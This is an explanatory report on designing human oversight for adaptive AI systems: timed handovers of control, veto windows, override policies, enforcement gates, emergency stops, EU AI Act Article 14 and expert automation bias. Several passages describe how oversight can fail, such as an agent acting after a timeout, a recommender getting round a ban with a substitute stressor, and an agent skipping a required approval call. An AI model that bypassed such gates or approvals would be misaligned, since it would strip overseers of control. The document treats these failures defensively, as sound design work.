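Scerri and colleagues propose planning in advance who gets the decision, for how long, and what happens after that. They call this plan a *transfer-of-control strategy* and write it as a string of letters. H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the agent, and D is an action that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. The rule that failed is H(5)A, which gives the human five minutes and then lets the agent decide. Under HDHA, the agent asks the human, makes more time, asks again, and only then decides. A plan can also include several people,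 so a question that one trainer doesn't answer could go to a second trainer before the software acts.

To compare plans, the team calculates the expected utility of each. For H(*T*)A, where the human has until time *T*, it is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) × [*Q*ₕ(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) × [*Q*ₐ(*T*) − *W*(*T*)]

- *p*(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, so *p*(*t*) d*t* is the chance that the reply comes in a very short interval around *t*.
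- *Q*ₕ(*t*) is the expected value of the human's decision at that time, allowing for the chance that it is wrong and the harm this would do.
- *W*(*t*) is the total cost of having waited until *t*.
- The integral adds up the results for every moment at which a reply might come before *T*, weighting each by its probability.
- *S*(*T*) is the chance that no reply has come by *T*. The last bracket is the value of the agent's decision, minus the cost of waiting until then.

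Suppose software asks a trainer how to set up the next scenario while the trainees wait. The trainer's decision is worth 10 and the software's is worth 4. Reply times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 minutes, so the chance of a reply in the next minute is the same however long the software has already waited. Each minute of waiting subtracts 0.2 from the value of the decision until a deadline at 10 minutes, when the group loses its slot. From then on, the total subtracted is 20.

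The trainer has a 1 − e⁻², or about 86%, chance of replying before the deadline. These replies contribute 8.65 for the decisions minus 0.59 for the waiting, a net of about 8.05. In the other 14% of cases, software that keeps waiting gets a decision worth 10 but loses 20, which lowers the total to 6.7. Software that takes control back just before the deadline gets 4 − 2 = 2 in those cases, which raises the total to 8.3.

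The table also shows what happens if the software's decision is worth −30, perhaps because it sometimes picks a dangerous scenario. The safe default is to repeat the last scenario, which is worth 0:

| Plan | Software's decision is worth 4 | Software's decision is worth −30 |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides at once | 4.0 | −30.0 |
| Wait for the trainer indefinitely | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Software decides after 5 minutes | 7.2 | −5.3 |
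| Software decides just before the deadline | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| Safe default just before the deadline | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Postpone the deadline by 10 minutes at a cost of 1, then software decides | 8.8 | 8.2 |

If the software's decisions are good, it should take control back at the last moment. If they are worth −30, taking control back at the last moment is worse than waiting for the expert, and a five-minute limit does very badly. In this example, taking control back and waiting are equally good when the software's decisions are worth −8. Scerri and colleagues' model points to the same problem in the Elves. H(5)A, in which the agent takes over after five minutes, did well when the agent's decisions were about as good as the user's, but very badly when the user's were ten times better.

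**When the agent's errors are costly, a time-out should therefore lead to a safe default.** This performs slightly worse when the agent is good (7.8 against 8.3) but avoids most of the loss when it isn't. Experts need to choose the default beforehand, and doing nothing isn't always the safest choice. For a patient who depends on insulin, keeping the previous settings may be safer than giving none.

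In the example, the software should wait so long before taking over because each further minute brings an 18% chance of a reply worth 6 more than the software's own decision, and loses only 0.2 in value. Waiting stops being worthwhile only because of the jump at 10 minutes. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that the agent should take control back if, at some point, the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the difference in value between the human's decision and its own.

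### Buying time

In the table, postponing the deadline is the best plan in both columns. The chance that the trainer still hasn't replied after 20 minutes is only 2%, so the quality of the software's decision hardly matters. This ranking depends on how much postponing costs. With good software, postponing is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 4.3.

Extending the deadline helps most when the chance of a prompt reply is neither very high nor very low, because a user who is about to answer doesn't need the extra time and one who is unlikely to answer won't use it. The disruption also tends to grow with each delay, as it did for the people whose meeting was moved almost 50 times. Scerri and colleagues' later version allowed at most three delays per meeting, and because it planned ahead, it tended to choose one long delay over a series of short ones.

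Some processes are hard to delay until the expert answers. A trainer can extend a quiet phase of an exercise, but a radiotherapy patient's bladder keeps filling while staff wait for an oncologist.

The later version computed the best action for each of 2,800 combinations of circumstances, such as the user's location and the time left before the meeting. Between June and December 2000, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings and repeated none of the four kinds of mistake. The remaining errors typically involved asking the user a few minutes too early. Users could also set their own limits, and some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday classed them as late and postponed the meeting.

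This is encouraging, though the developers were among the users and nobody ran the two versions side by side. Simulations suggest that the approach is useful beyond meetings. In randomly generated problems with 3 to 25 possible decision makers, the best plan transferred control more than once in 70% of cases. It was usually best to hand the decision to the best decision maker and wait if waiting did very little harm, but to give that person only a brief chance before acting if waiting did a lot.

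However, the meeting software treated every user reply as correct. It also planned for each decision separately, even though a person who receives ten questions at once will answer each more slowly.

### Approval first, or a chance to veto?

A veto window is a plan of the form H(*T*)A, because the software acts if the human does not answer by time *T*. Sign-off with a time limit gives the human the same time, but the safe default applies if there is no answer. In the example, the veto window is slightly better when the software's unreviewed decisions are worth 4 (8.3 against 7.8) and much worse when they are worth −30 (3.7 against 7.8). A veto window also makes silence harder to interpret, because the trainer may have agreed with the siren or may never have looked at the screen.

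Aviation researchers call these arrangements *management by consent* and *management by exception*. In Olson and Sarter's survey, *Automation Management Strategies: Pilot Preferences and Operational Experiences*, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred consent, mostly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. Time pressure and high workload make approvals harder to give, but they may also make people more likely to miss a countdown.

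Requiring pilots to consent to automated actions gives them less control than they might think. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict: either the instruction included incompatible goals, or the aircraft's automation would carry it out inappropriately. Pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worse with the second kind of conflict, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

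Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes how some flight computers delete the altitude limits for the descent when a pilot selects a different runway. Pilots often don't check for this because they only asked for a new runway. Similarly, a trainer could approve "more stress" without realising that the system will worsen the patient's condition as well as start the siren. An approval screen should therefore list everything that will change.

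People can also miss errors after finding the right information. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) describes a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to spot an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. When a system loaded instructions into the flight computer automatically, pilots became less aware of their own altitude and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a height above them. When the aircraft climbed instead, some began to look for a fault in the autopilot. Olson also reports that pilots who had high trust in air traffic control, or low trust in the automation, detected fewer conflicts, so distrust alone evidently doesn't make people good at checking.

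In the earlier comparison of sign-off with a veto window, the miss rate did not depend on how long the trainer had. If time pressure raises the miss rate, as it did for the pilots, a shorter limit leaves more recommendations unanswered and also leads the trainer to make more mistakes with the rest. In the expected-utility formula, *S*(*T*) would rise and *Q*ₕ would fall.

Olson and Sarter's experiment didn't include a veto condition, so it can't show which arrangement is better. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) came closer to a comparison. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones with one of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator stopped them within 30 seconds. At the level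 below, the software recommended schedule changes and the operator carried them out. When plans changed often, the veto group scored significantly higher.

The number of approvals may not explain this. The group that received recommendations also had a display that highlighted busy periods far ahead, which tempted operators to rearrange the whole schedule while more urgent tasks waited. Each group also had only three people. Mitchell and colleagues cite an earlier study of drone supervision by Ruff and colleagues in which management by consent did better than management by exception, so the evidence on overall performance is mixed.

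In the drone experiment's veto group, operators correctly cancelled an attack 13 times but used the cancel button for only five of these. They often removed the target from the drone's plan instead, although this took more steps. A system with a veto window should therefore also check for other signs of refusal. For example, if the trainer turns off all sound effects during the countdown, the system shouldn't start the siren just because nobody pressed "stop".

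There is also a practical argument for vetoes. Drawing on a survey of 113 software practitioners, Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* that people in industry should supervise adaptation rather than take part in it all the time, so that they don't become a bottleneck. This is reasonable for small, reversible changes. When a wrong action could do serious harm, the worked example favours sign-off with a safe default, and the pilot studies suggest giving the reviewer as much time as the process allows.

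### Why the person is silent

The exponential distribution in the example implies that a trainer who has not answered a message for ten minutes is as likely to answer in the next minute as one who has just received it. This assumption is convenient but doubtful, because a trainer who has not replied by then may have left the tablet in another room.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the trainer never sees the question, and that never getting a decision is worth 0. The value of waiting indefinitely then falls from 6.7 to 1.4, while the value of using the safe default just before the deadline falls only from 7.8 to 5.8. Even a modest chance that the trainer never sees the question is a strong reason to have a time limit.

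In *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cámara, Moreno and Garlan study software that changes its own structure while it runs. Their example system collects data from sensors on wind towers and solar panels. When new devices overload it, the system can automatically activate another processor, but it can attach only the new devices to that processor. A human operator takes longer but can redistribute all the devices, which makes better use of the equipment. Whether to involve the operator depends on how likely the operator is to do the job, and how quickly.

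Their model describes the person by *opportunity*, *willingness* and *capability*, which they adapt from research on computer security. Opportunity is whether the person is in a position to act, such as having access to the right place. Willingness can vary with stress, fatigue and attention, and capability depends on factors such as training. The team combines these with the possible actions of the software and its environment in a *stochastic game*, a model in which several players make moves with partly random results. A program can then calculate how well each arrangement is likely to perform.

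Applied to the trainer, the three factors call for different responses to the same silence:

| What is missing | What has happened | What the system could do |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | The tablet has lost its connection | Ask another trainer, or go straight to the safe default |
| Willingness | The trainer has seen the question but is busy with a trainee | Buy time, or ask again at a quieter moment |
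| Capability | The trainer can't tell whether the ECG supports the recommendation | Send the question to someone who can |

A longer time limit helps only in the case in the second row. The system can often detect a lost connection, and it could show whether anyone has opened the message. It would be harder to tell whether a trainer is busy or unsure, so "not now" and "can't judge" buttons might be worth the space.

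Estimating these probabilities for individual people is harder than writing them into a model. A trainer's willingness to answer may change within minutes, and tracking it would mean monitoring the trainer as well as the trainee. Simple records of how often trainers answer each kind of question and how long they take may be enough to set a time limit.

Advance warning could also make a timely answer more likely. In *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems*, Li, Cámara and colleagues (2021) examine how software can prepare people for upcoming tasks. The trainers who helped design the siren system had similarly asked for notice of scheduled events.

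### When the approval arrives too late

Suppose the software recommends a siren because the trainee is calm. The trainer is busy and doesn't press "accept" until 40 seconds later. By then the simulated patient has stopped breathing and the trainee is close to panic, so the reason for the siren no longer applies.

A stale approval, one that comes after the situation has changed, can make a good recommendation harmful even if no one makes an error of judgement. If a stress level lasts two minutes on average and can end at any moment, it has about a 72% chance of lasting another 40 seconds. A recommendation that had a 90% chance of being right when it appeared would have only about a 64% chance after 40 seconds, assuming it is always wrong once the stress level has changed.

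In the formula, the value of a decision can change with time. For the Elves, it often rose as a meeting approached, because users could better judge whether they would be on time. The value of approving a siren mostly falls as time passes.

There is little direct evidence on stale approvals. The closest evidence is from the drone experiment, in which commanders sometimes withdrew a target already in the plan. A red message and a sound announced the change, but the drones still destroyed withdrawn targets eight times, seven of them in the busier session. The number didn't differ significantly between levels of automation. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that operators with the least automation were absorbed in routinely scanning the display, while those with a veto had left firing to the software. An alert about a change is therefore a weak safeguard when the old instruction stays in force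 until someone cancels it.

Approvals that expire automatically are safer. Cámara and colleagues' adaptation language gives each step a condition that must hold before the software may choose it, and a test of whether the step worked. Waiting for a person delays the step after its condition has been checked, so the software should check the condition again when the approval arrives. The siren system already estimates stress every five seconds, so a second check adds almost no work. Radiotherapy staff do the same when they scan the patient again after approving a plan.

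If the condition no longer holds, the software should leave the siren off and tell the trainer. Otherwise the trainer may think the trainee is coping well with a siren that never sounded. A recommendation also needs an expiry time, since some changes, such as a new aim for the exercise, don't appear in the sensor data. Each approval should apply only to the recommendation that was on the screen. If the software replaces the siren with an aggressive dog just as the trainer presses "accept", it shouldn't release the dog.

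A refusal should still count if it arrives late. If the trainer presses "reject" a second after the countdown ends, the software should turn the siren off.

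## How is an override carried out?

An *override policy* specifies in advance which recommendations a trainer's rejection covers and for how long. The system estimates stress every five seconds, so if rejecting a siren blocked only the recommendation on the screen, the same siren could come back up to twelve times a minute. If the rejection blocked every stressor for the rest of the session, one click would end the adaptive part of the exercise.

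### A policy for the siren

Here is an invented policy for refusing a siren:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may override? | Any trainer assigned to the session |
| What does the override cover? | All sudden loud noises, for this trainee only |
| How long does it last? | Ten minutes, or until the scenario ends if that comes first |
| What state follows? | A siren that hasn't started stays off, and one that is playing stops within a second. The rest of the exercise continues |
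| Who may lift it early? | The trainer who refused, or the lead trainer, but never the software |
| What does the software record? | The recommendation, its confidence and the sensor data behind it; who refused it, when and why; whether the siren was silent afterwards; when the override ended and who or what ended it |

A refusal might then pass through the software like this:

1. At 14:02:10 the stress estimate is low, and the recommender proposes a siren as recommendation 37.
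2. A separate program, the gate, checks the proposal against the safety envelope and any overrides in force. It finds no problem, but new stressors need sign-off, so it sends the proposal to the trainer's tablet.
3. At 14:02:18 the trainer presses "reject" and selects the reason "trainee busy with airway".
4. The gate marks recommendation 37 as refused, so that a late "accept" from a second tablet has no effect. It also adds a temporary rule against sudden loud noises until 14:12:18.
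5. The gate checks that the siren is silent, and the tablet shows "Siren refused. No loud noises until 14:12."
6. At 14:02:23 stress is still low, and the recommender proposes a car alarm. The gate blocks it and logs the attempt without interrupting the trainer.
7. At 14:12:18 the temporary rule expires and the tablet shows a notice. The next siren needs sign-off as before.

The policy covers a category of stressor because a rule against sirens alone would let the recommender get the same effect with another sound, such as a car alarm. The gate also checks the loudspeaker's actual state, because a "stop" command can fail to reach it.

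The ten-minute limit works when a trainee is briefly busy, but not when an electrode is loose. If the trainer refuses the siren because the sensor data are wrong, the override should last until someone fixes the sensor. The interface could therefore offer two reasons beside the "reject" button, "not now" and "faulty data", with a different duration for each.

### Refusing, modifying, pausing, stopping and rolling back

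A complete policy needs rules for five kinds of override:

| Act | The siren | The exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Doesn't start | Continues unchanged |
| Modify | Starts in the form the trainer chose, if the limits allow it | Continues with the changed siren |
| Pause | Falls silent, but can resume | Freezes, and the software saves its state |
| Stop | Ends | Ends in a safe state, and only a trainer can restart it |
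| Roll back | Ends | Continues with the settings from before the siren |

If a system has a stop button but no pause button, a trainer who wants thirty seconds to talk to the trainee may put up with a bad adaptation rather than end the session and lose the exercise.

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) proposes designing systems to support interventions. An *intervention* changes how an automated process behaves for a limited time, after which the system takes over again. It differs from an emergency stop, which ends the process, and from reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. A system has *intervenability* if its interface supports the whole range of useful interventions and lets users end them and correct their unwanted effects.

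Herrmann's main example is a car that parks itself. If small children are coming, the driver can halt the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll over the soil around a tree, the driver can take the wheel for a moment or make the car turn earlier this one time. These interventions require increasing mental effort, because the last one requires some idea of how the car decides when to turn. The equivalents for the trainer would be pausing the recommender, choosing the stressors by hand for five minutes, and lowering the target stress level until the end of the scenario.

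Herrmann wants the system to return to normal by itself, and the user to see clearly that it has. This prevents the common mistake of switching off a function for good reason and forgetting to switch it back on. But a faulty function also comes back by itself, so the siren policy needs a separate rule for bad data. Herrmann also treats intervention as an exception, so if trainers have to refuse sirens in every session, someone should change the recommender.

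### Checking a modified recommendation again

The gate checked the original siren against the safety envelope, but nobody has checked the trainer's modified version. Suppose the envelope caps the total sound level at 85 decibels (dB), and the recommender proposes an 80 dB siren in a scene where a generator already produces 80 dB. Two equally loud sources together are 3 dB louder than one, so the total would be 83 dB. If the trainer turns the siren up to 84 dB, the siren alone is still below the cap, but the total rises to about 85.5 dB.

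Changing the timing can cause the same problem. If the trainer delays the siren by two minutes and an aggressive dog enters the scene in the meantime, the siren may exceed a limit on the number of simultaneous stressors. The software should therefore check a modified recommendation when the trainer submits it and again just before it takes effect.

When a modification breaks a limit, the software should show the trainer the highest permitted siren level, about 83.3 dB, and ask for a new decision. If it silently reduced the siren to that level, the trainer would have approved one level and got another.

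The limits should apply to trainers' overrides as well as to the AI, though some trainers may object that they were meant only for the AI. Experts set the limits before the session, with time to think, and a trainer in the middle of an exercise may not remember the generator. A lead trainer could still be allowed to change the limits, as a separate action with its own log entry.

### What a rollback can't undo

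Rollback works well for settings. The software can save the siren's volume, the weather in the scene and the mannequin's condition before each adaptation, then restore them. The designer still has to choose what to restore. If the trainee has treated the patient's breathing since the siren started, returning the mannequin to its earlier condition would erase correct work, so overriding the siren should probably restore only what that adaptation changed.

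No command can undo the trainee's fright or a dose of insulin or radiation. The only remedy is *compensation*, a new action that reduces the harm. A patient who has had too much insulin can eat sugar, and a pump can reduce later doses. A trainer can add a quiet phase and explain the siren in the debrief. Compensation can fail or have side effects, so it needs its own check against the safety envelope.

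*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for controlling robots that plan their own actions. Developers state for each action whether and how the robot can reverse it. The entry for picking up an object is "release and retract", which shows how loosely engineers use the word "rollback", because letting go of a glass in mid-air doesn't return it to the table. In simulation, rollback succeeded only 53% of the time. Some actions had no reversible state, and for those that did, rollback succeeded in 88–92% of attempts. Recovery of any kind, including trying again or switching to a safer method, succeeded 91% of the time.

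When an action is irreversible, most of the protection has to come before it. A "roll back" button next to an insulin dose would be misleading, and a label such as "reduce next dose" would be more accurate.

### People accept more when they can modify

Letting people modify a system's output also affects whether they use the system at all. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) examines why people tend to abandon an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do, and how to reduce that tendency. In three studies, participants did forecasting tasks with money at stake and chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to choose the imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. They still preferred it when they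 could make only very limited changes.

This is a good argument for a "modify" button when the system is usually better than the user. A trainer who can lower the siren's volume may accept a useful siren they would otherwise have refused.

Letting people make small adjustments to a recommendation may make them more willing to accept it even when it is badly wrong. Suppose an insulin dose is ten units too high and the interface lets a doctor change it by at most two. The doctor may feel in control, but the adjusted dose is still at least eight units too high. Limits on modification are reasonable only if the expert can also refuse the recommendation outright. Dietvorst and colleagues gave participants an algorithm that was worth using, so their results don't show how people would treat one that had started to fail.

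### Rules that software can enforce

KAoS is an early system for writing policies in a form that software can enforce, so they don't depend on people remembering them, as rules in a staff handbook do. Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues describe it in *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services in KAoS*. The system, developed with funding from the US military and NASA, controls software agents from outside without needing their cooperation. Administrators can change the policies while the agents run.

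KAoS has two main kinds of rule. An *authorisation* permits or forbids an action, and an *obligation* requires an action or waives the requirement. Each rule controls a class of actions and has a priority, a time stamp and a place of enforcement. The class can specify who acts and on what, so a rule can apply to one agent, a group or everyone in a certain place.

Rules can conflict in three ways: one permits what another forbids, one requires what another waives, or one requires what another forbids. To resolve conflicts, KAoS works through the rules in order of priority:

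1. It compares each rule with every rule of lower priority.
2. If two rules are of opposing kinds and have at least one action in common, they conflict.
3. It keeps the higher-priority rule and narrows the other as little as possible, sometimes splitting it into several rules.
4. It shows an administrator the result for approval, then sends the new rules to the programs that enforce them.

In a military exercise, a fictional country called Arabello prohibited its agents from communicating with outsiders. A second rule, with higher priority, let one agent send its allies reports about enemy submarines. KAoS replaced the general ban with three narrower ones that did not cover those reports.

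The siren policy would work in much the same way:

| Priority | Rule as written | Rule after KAoS resolves the conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Until 14:12, the recommender may not start loud noises | Unchanged |
| 2 | The recommender may start a siren that a trainer has approved | It may do so only after 14:12 |
| 1 | The recommender may not start any stressor | It may not start any other stressor, or a siren without approval |

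KAoS keeps a link to the original version of each narrowed rule, so when a temporary override such as the ban on loud noises expires, the software can restore the original permission without anyone rewriting it. KAoS can also detect conflicts between general and specific rules, so a ban on "loud noises" covers a new car alarm if someone has classified the alarm as a loud noise.

KAoS lets administrators set a default that either permits or forbids any action no rule covers. Forbidding by default is safer for stressors. If a developer adds an explosion to the scenario and forgets to write a rule for it, the explosion won't happen.

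Obligations are harder to enforce than prohibitions, because software can block a forbidden siren but can't make a person or program act. In Bradshaw and colleagues' example, an agent must report to its supervisor every five minutes. KAoS can usually only check for the report and respond if it doesn't come, for example by reducing the agent's permissions. Sometimes it can fulfill the obligation itself by querying the agent's status and sending the report. Similarly, the gate can write the log entry for each refusal, but it can't make a busy trainer answer, so approvals need time limits.

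### A gate outside the AI

Qin and colleagues put the rules for robot actions in a separate layer between the planning AI and the robot. If the rules were built into the AI, a fault in the AI could disable them too. The AI can only make requests. The layer first checks whether the robot may use the requested ability in its current setting, then allows, modifies or denies the request or passes it to a person. While the robot acts, the layer monitors for problems and can pause, stop or roll back the action, or hand over control. Organisations can change the rules without retraining the AI.

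This works only if commands can reach the robot no other way. In the siren system, the loudspeaker would have to accept commands only from the gate, since a forgotten connection between the recommender and the sound software would let recommendations bypass the policy.

Qin and colleagues tested the design on a simulated robot arm mounted on a mobile base. One test covered medium- and high-risk actions in a space shared with people, where the rules required human approval. The gate blocked 100% of the unapproved requests, and without the approval mechanism all of them went ahead. No person took part, and the program generated approvals at random. The test therefore shows that the gate worked as programmed, as one would expect of a rule of this kind, but not whether a human reviewer would have approved the right actions.

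The wider tests, with 1,000 simulated trials per task, are more informative about where a gate is weak:

| | No gate | Checks beforehand only | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised requests blocked | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| Violations detected during an action | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| Successful recovery from failures | 33% | 32% | 91% |

Every action that reached the robot had passed the gate, but in one set of trials the gate let through 17 of 507 unauthorised requests. Some of these involved a robot using a permitted ability in the wrong setting. A check made before the robot moves also can't detect a person who later walks into its path, so a gate needs to keep checking during the movement.

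The team set the simulation's probability of detecting a violation in each environment, and these probabilities averaged 60%, so the 61% result is weak evidence of how well a real monitor would work. The layer also detected people coming too close only 25% of the time, largely because it ignored that signal in environments where people were not expected.

The gate refused no legitimate requests in the simulation, but Qin and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's clear division between permitted and forbidden actions, and they expect false refusals in practice. Speed is unlikely to be a problem, because the checks before an action took less than a millionth of a second, and they expect communication on a real robot to add only 100 to 500 millionths of a second per call.

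### A separate component for approvals

The gate needs some way to reach the right person. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose a shared approval component that many AI agents can use. Developers usually write approval steps into each application separately, so the rules differ from one to the next and the records end up scattered. In the proposed design, an organisation defines four things in one place:

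- **When** a person is needed, for example because an action is expensive, confidence is low or the case is unusual.
- **Who** that person is. The component looks this up by role, so the rule can name "the lead trainer" and still work when the shift changes.
- **What** the person can do, such as approve, correct, add information or only observe.
- **Where** the question goes, such as a dashboard for routine matters or a text message for urgent ones.

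The agent sends the component a request with the current state of the task, the proposed action, its confidence and any constraints. The component finds the person, delivers the question and returns the answer, and the agent uses the answer to continue the task.

This would make approvals more consistent, but it relies on the agent to call the approval component when a decision meets the conditions. If a faulty agent doesn't recognise such a decision, nobody is asked to approve it. Qin and colleagues' design avoids this weakness. Having the gate call the component would be safer, because the agent couldn't skip it.

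The answer may come from a human or an automated evaluation. The log should record which, because someone who reads only "approved" could think a person had looked at the siren when none had.

### When two experts disagree

Suppose one trainer accepts the siren and another refuses it two seconds later. KAoS relied on priorities that people assigned as numbers. Bradshaw and colleagues planned to add other criteria, including the authority of whoever made each rule, which rule came first and whether prohibitions outrank permissions. Each criterion would settle the dispute between the trainers differently:

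- If the **latest command** wins, the siren may go on and off as the trainers take turns, and a slow connection can change the result.
- If the **senior trainer** wins, someone watching from another room can overrule the person standing next to the trainee.
- If the **safer command** wins, the siren stops at once, and the trainers can discuss it afterwards.

The third rule is best for the siren, because a missed siren does little harm. The lead trainer could then lift the refusal, but only through a deliberate second step that shows who refused and why. Otherwise they might override a colleague without knowing it.

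This rule doesn't help when neither choice is clearly safer. If one doctor wants to raise an insulin dose and another wants to lower it, the software could keep the current dose for a short time and call a third doctor named in the policy. It should not average the two proposals, because the doctors may disagree about the diagnosis, and then neither would support the average.

### Emergency access

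Permissions can also stop someone from intervening when needed, for example if the trainee faints while the only authorised trainer is in the next room. Hospitals have a similar problem with locked patient records. Some use "break-glass" access, which lets staff bypass the normal permissions in an emergency and explain why afterwards.

For the siren system, anyone in the room should be able to stop the exercise by pressing a physical button, without a password. Emergency access to anything else should be narrower. An assistant might get the power to remove stressors for ten minutes, with an immediate message to the lead trainer and a review after the session. No emergency requires adding stressors, so the policy shouldn't grant emergency access to do so.

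The button also has to work if the gate crashes. Qin and colleagues' design halts everything in that case, though they acknowledge that halting can cause failures when time is critical. Halting is a sensible default for an exercise, but an insulin pump should probably continue at a rate a doctor has approved in advance.

### What EU law will require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act turns several of these design choices into legal duties for high-risk AI systems. Under the current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people who oversee such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

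- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions,
- stay aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output,
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The system's provider must build in the necessary measures where technically feasible, identify measures for the organisation using the system to carry out, or do both. A hospital might therefore buy software with a stop button but have to decide which staff may press it.

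The Act doesn't specify how long an override lasts, what it covers or who may lift it. A system could therefore have both override and stop buttons and still propose sounding a siren five seconds after an operator refused it. That would arguably fall short of effective oversight, which the Act also requires. To meet the requirement to halt "in a safe state", someone has to work out what that state is for each process.

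Article 14 also requires two-person verification, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. According to recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the two may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate.

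The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who sees that the first has already confirmed the match may add little. If each reviewer misses 30% of wrong matches, 9% would get past both when they judge independently, and 30% would when the second always follows the first. The rule doesn't cover radiotherapy plans or insulin doses, though a hospital can adopt it voluntarily.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It is separate from the proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR. As of December 2026, the dates are:

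| Date | Systems that must comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification and certain uses in education and employment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Section A of Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

Software that plans radiotherapy or calculates insulin doses would probably come under the second date, as part of a medical device. The siren system is harder to classify because Annex III includes emotion recognition, and it is debatable whether estimating stress from a trainee's heartbeat counts. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

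Most systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A private training company that installs a siren system in 2027 might therefore never have to add a stop button under Article 14, while a competitor that buys a new model two years later would have to if the system counts as high-risk.

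## Do experts catch wrong recommendations?

Being able to override a system helps only if the expert notices when the system is wrong. Pretolesi and colleagues tested this with 17 trainers of medical first responders from Belgium, Spain and Greece, who had 15 years' experience on average. Only eight rejected a deliberately wrong suggestion.

### The trial with first-responder trainers

The trainers watched recorded exercises through the dashboard, which showed an estimate of the trainee's arousal and a reason for each suggestion. During each recording, the system twice suggested increasing the stress, for example by adding a siren or an aggressive dog. In one recording the trainee was calm, and both suggestions were appropriate. In the other the trainee was stressed but the software showed a neutral estimate, and trainers should have rejected the second suggestion.

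The team expected trust to fall after the misleading session, but overall it didn't. The trainers who rejected the wrong suggestion did report lower trust. They may have lost trust because they spotted the error, or they may have spotted it because they were already wary.

With only 17 people, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 77%, so the 53% used in the earlier calculations is rough. Because the sample was small, the team reported only descriptive statistics. The result is also hard to apply to live sessions because the trainers watched recordings. A trainer watching a video can't walk over to the trainee and has no real exercise to protect, but also has fewer distractions.

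Also, no trainer judged the stressed trainee without a suggestion on the screen. Some of the nine may have concluded on their own that the trainee could take more pressure.

The descriptions of the design also conflict. According to the methods section of the 2026 article, each trainer saw both recordings, and only the type of recording varied. Its results section and the abstract of the original conference paper, *Can I Trust You?* (2024), describe a 2 × 2 design that varied the trainee's stress and, separately, whether the sensor data matched it. A 2 × 2 design has four combinations, and it is unclear how many wrong suggestions each trainer would have seen. "Eight of 17" is easy to interpret only if each trainer saw exactly one.

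### Radiologists do worse when the AI is wrong

Experiments in radiology found the same weakness when each person judged more cases. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a rating presented as an AI system's. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

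| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The gap between the columns exaggerates the harm, because correct suggestions will have raised the scores in the first column. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the system was simulated.

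A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did test readers without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging blood vessels) in brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Moderately experienced readers did so in 14 with AI and 18 without, and very experienced readers in 19 both times. Extensive experience may therefore protect people in some tasks, but nine readers are too few to be sure.

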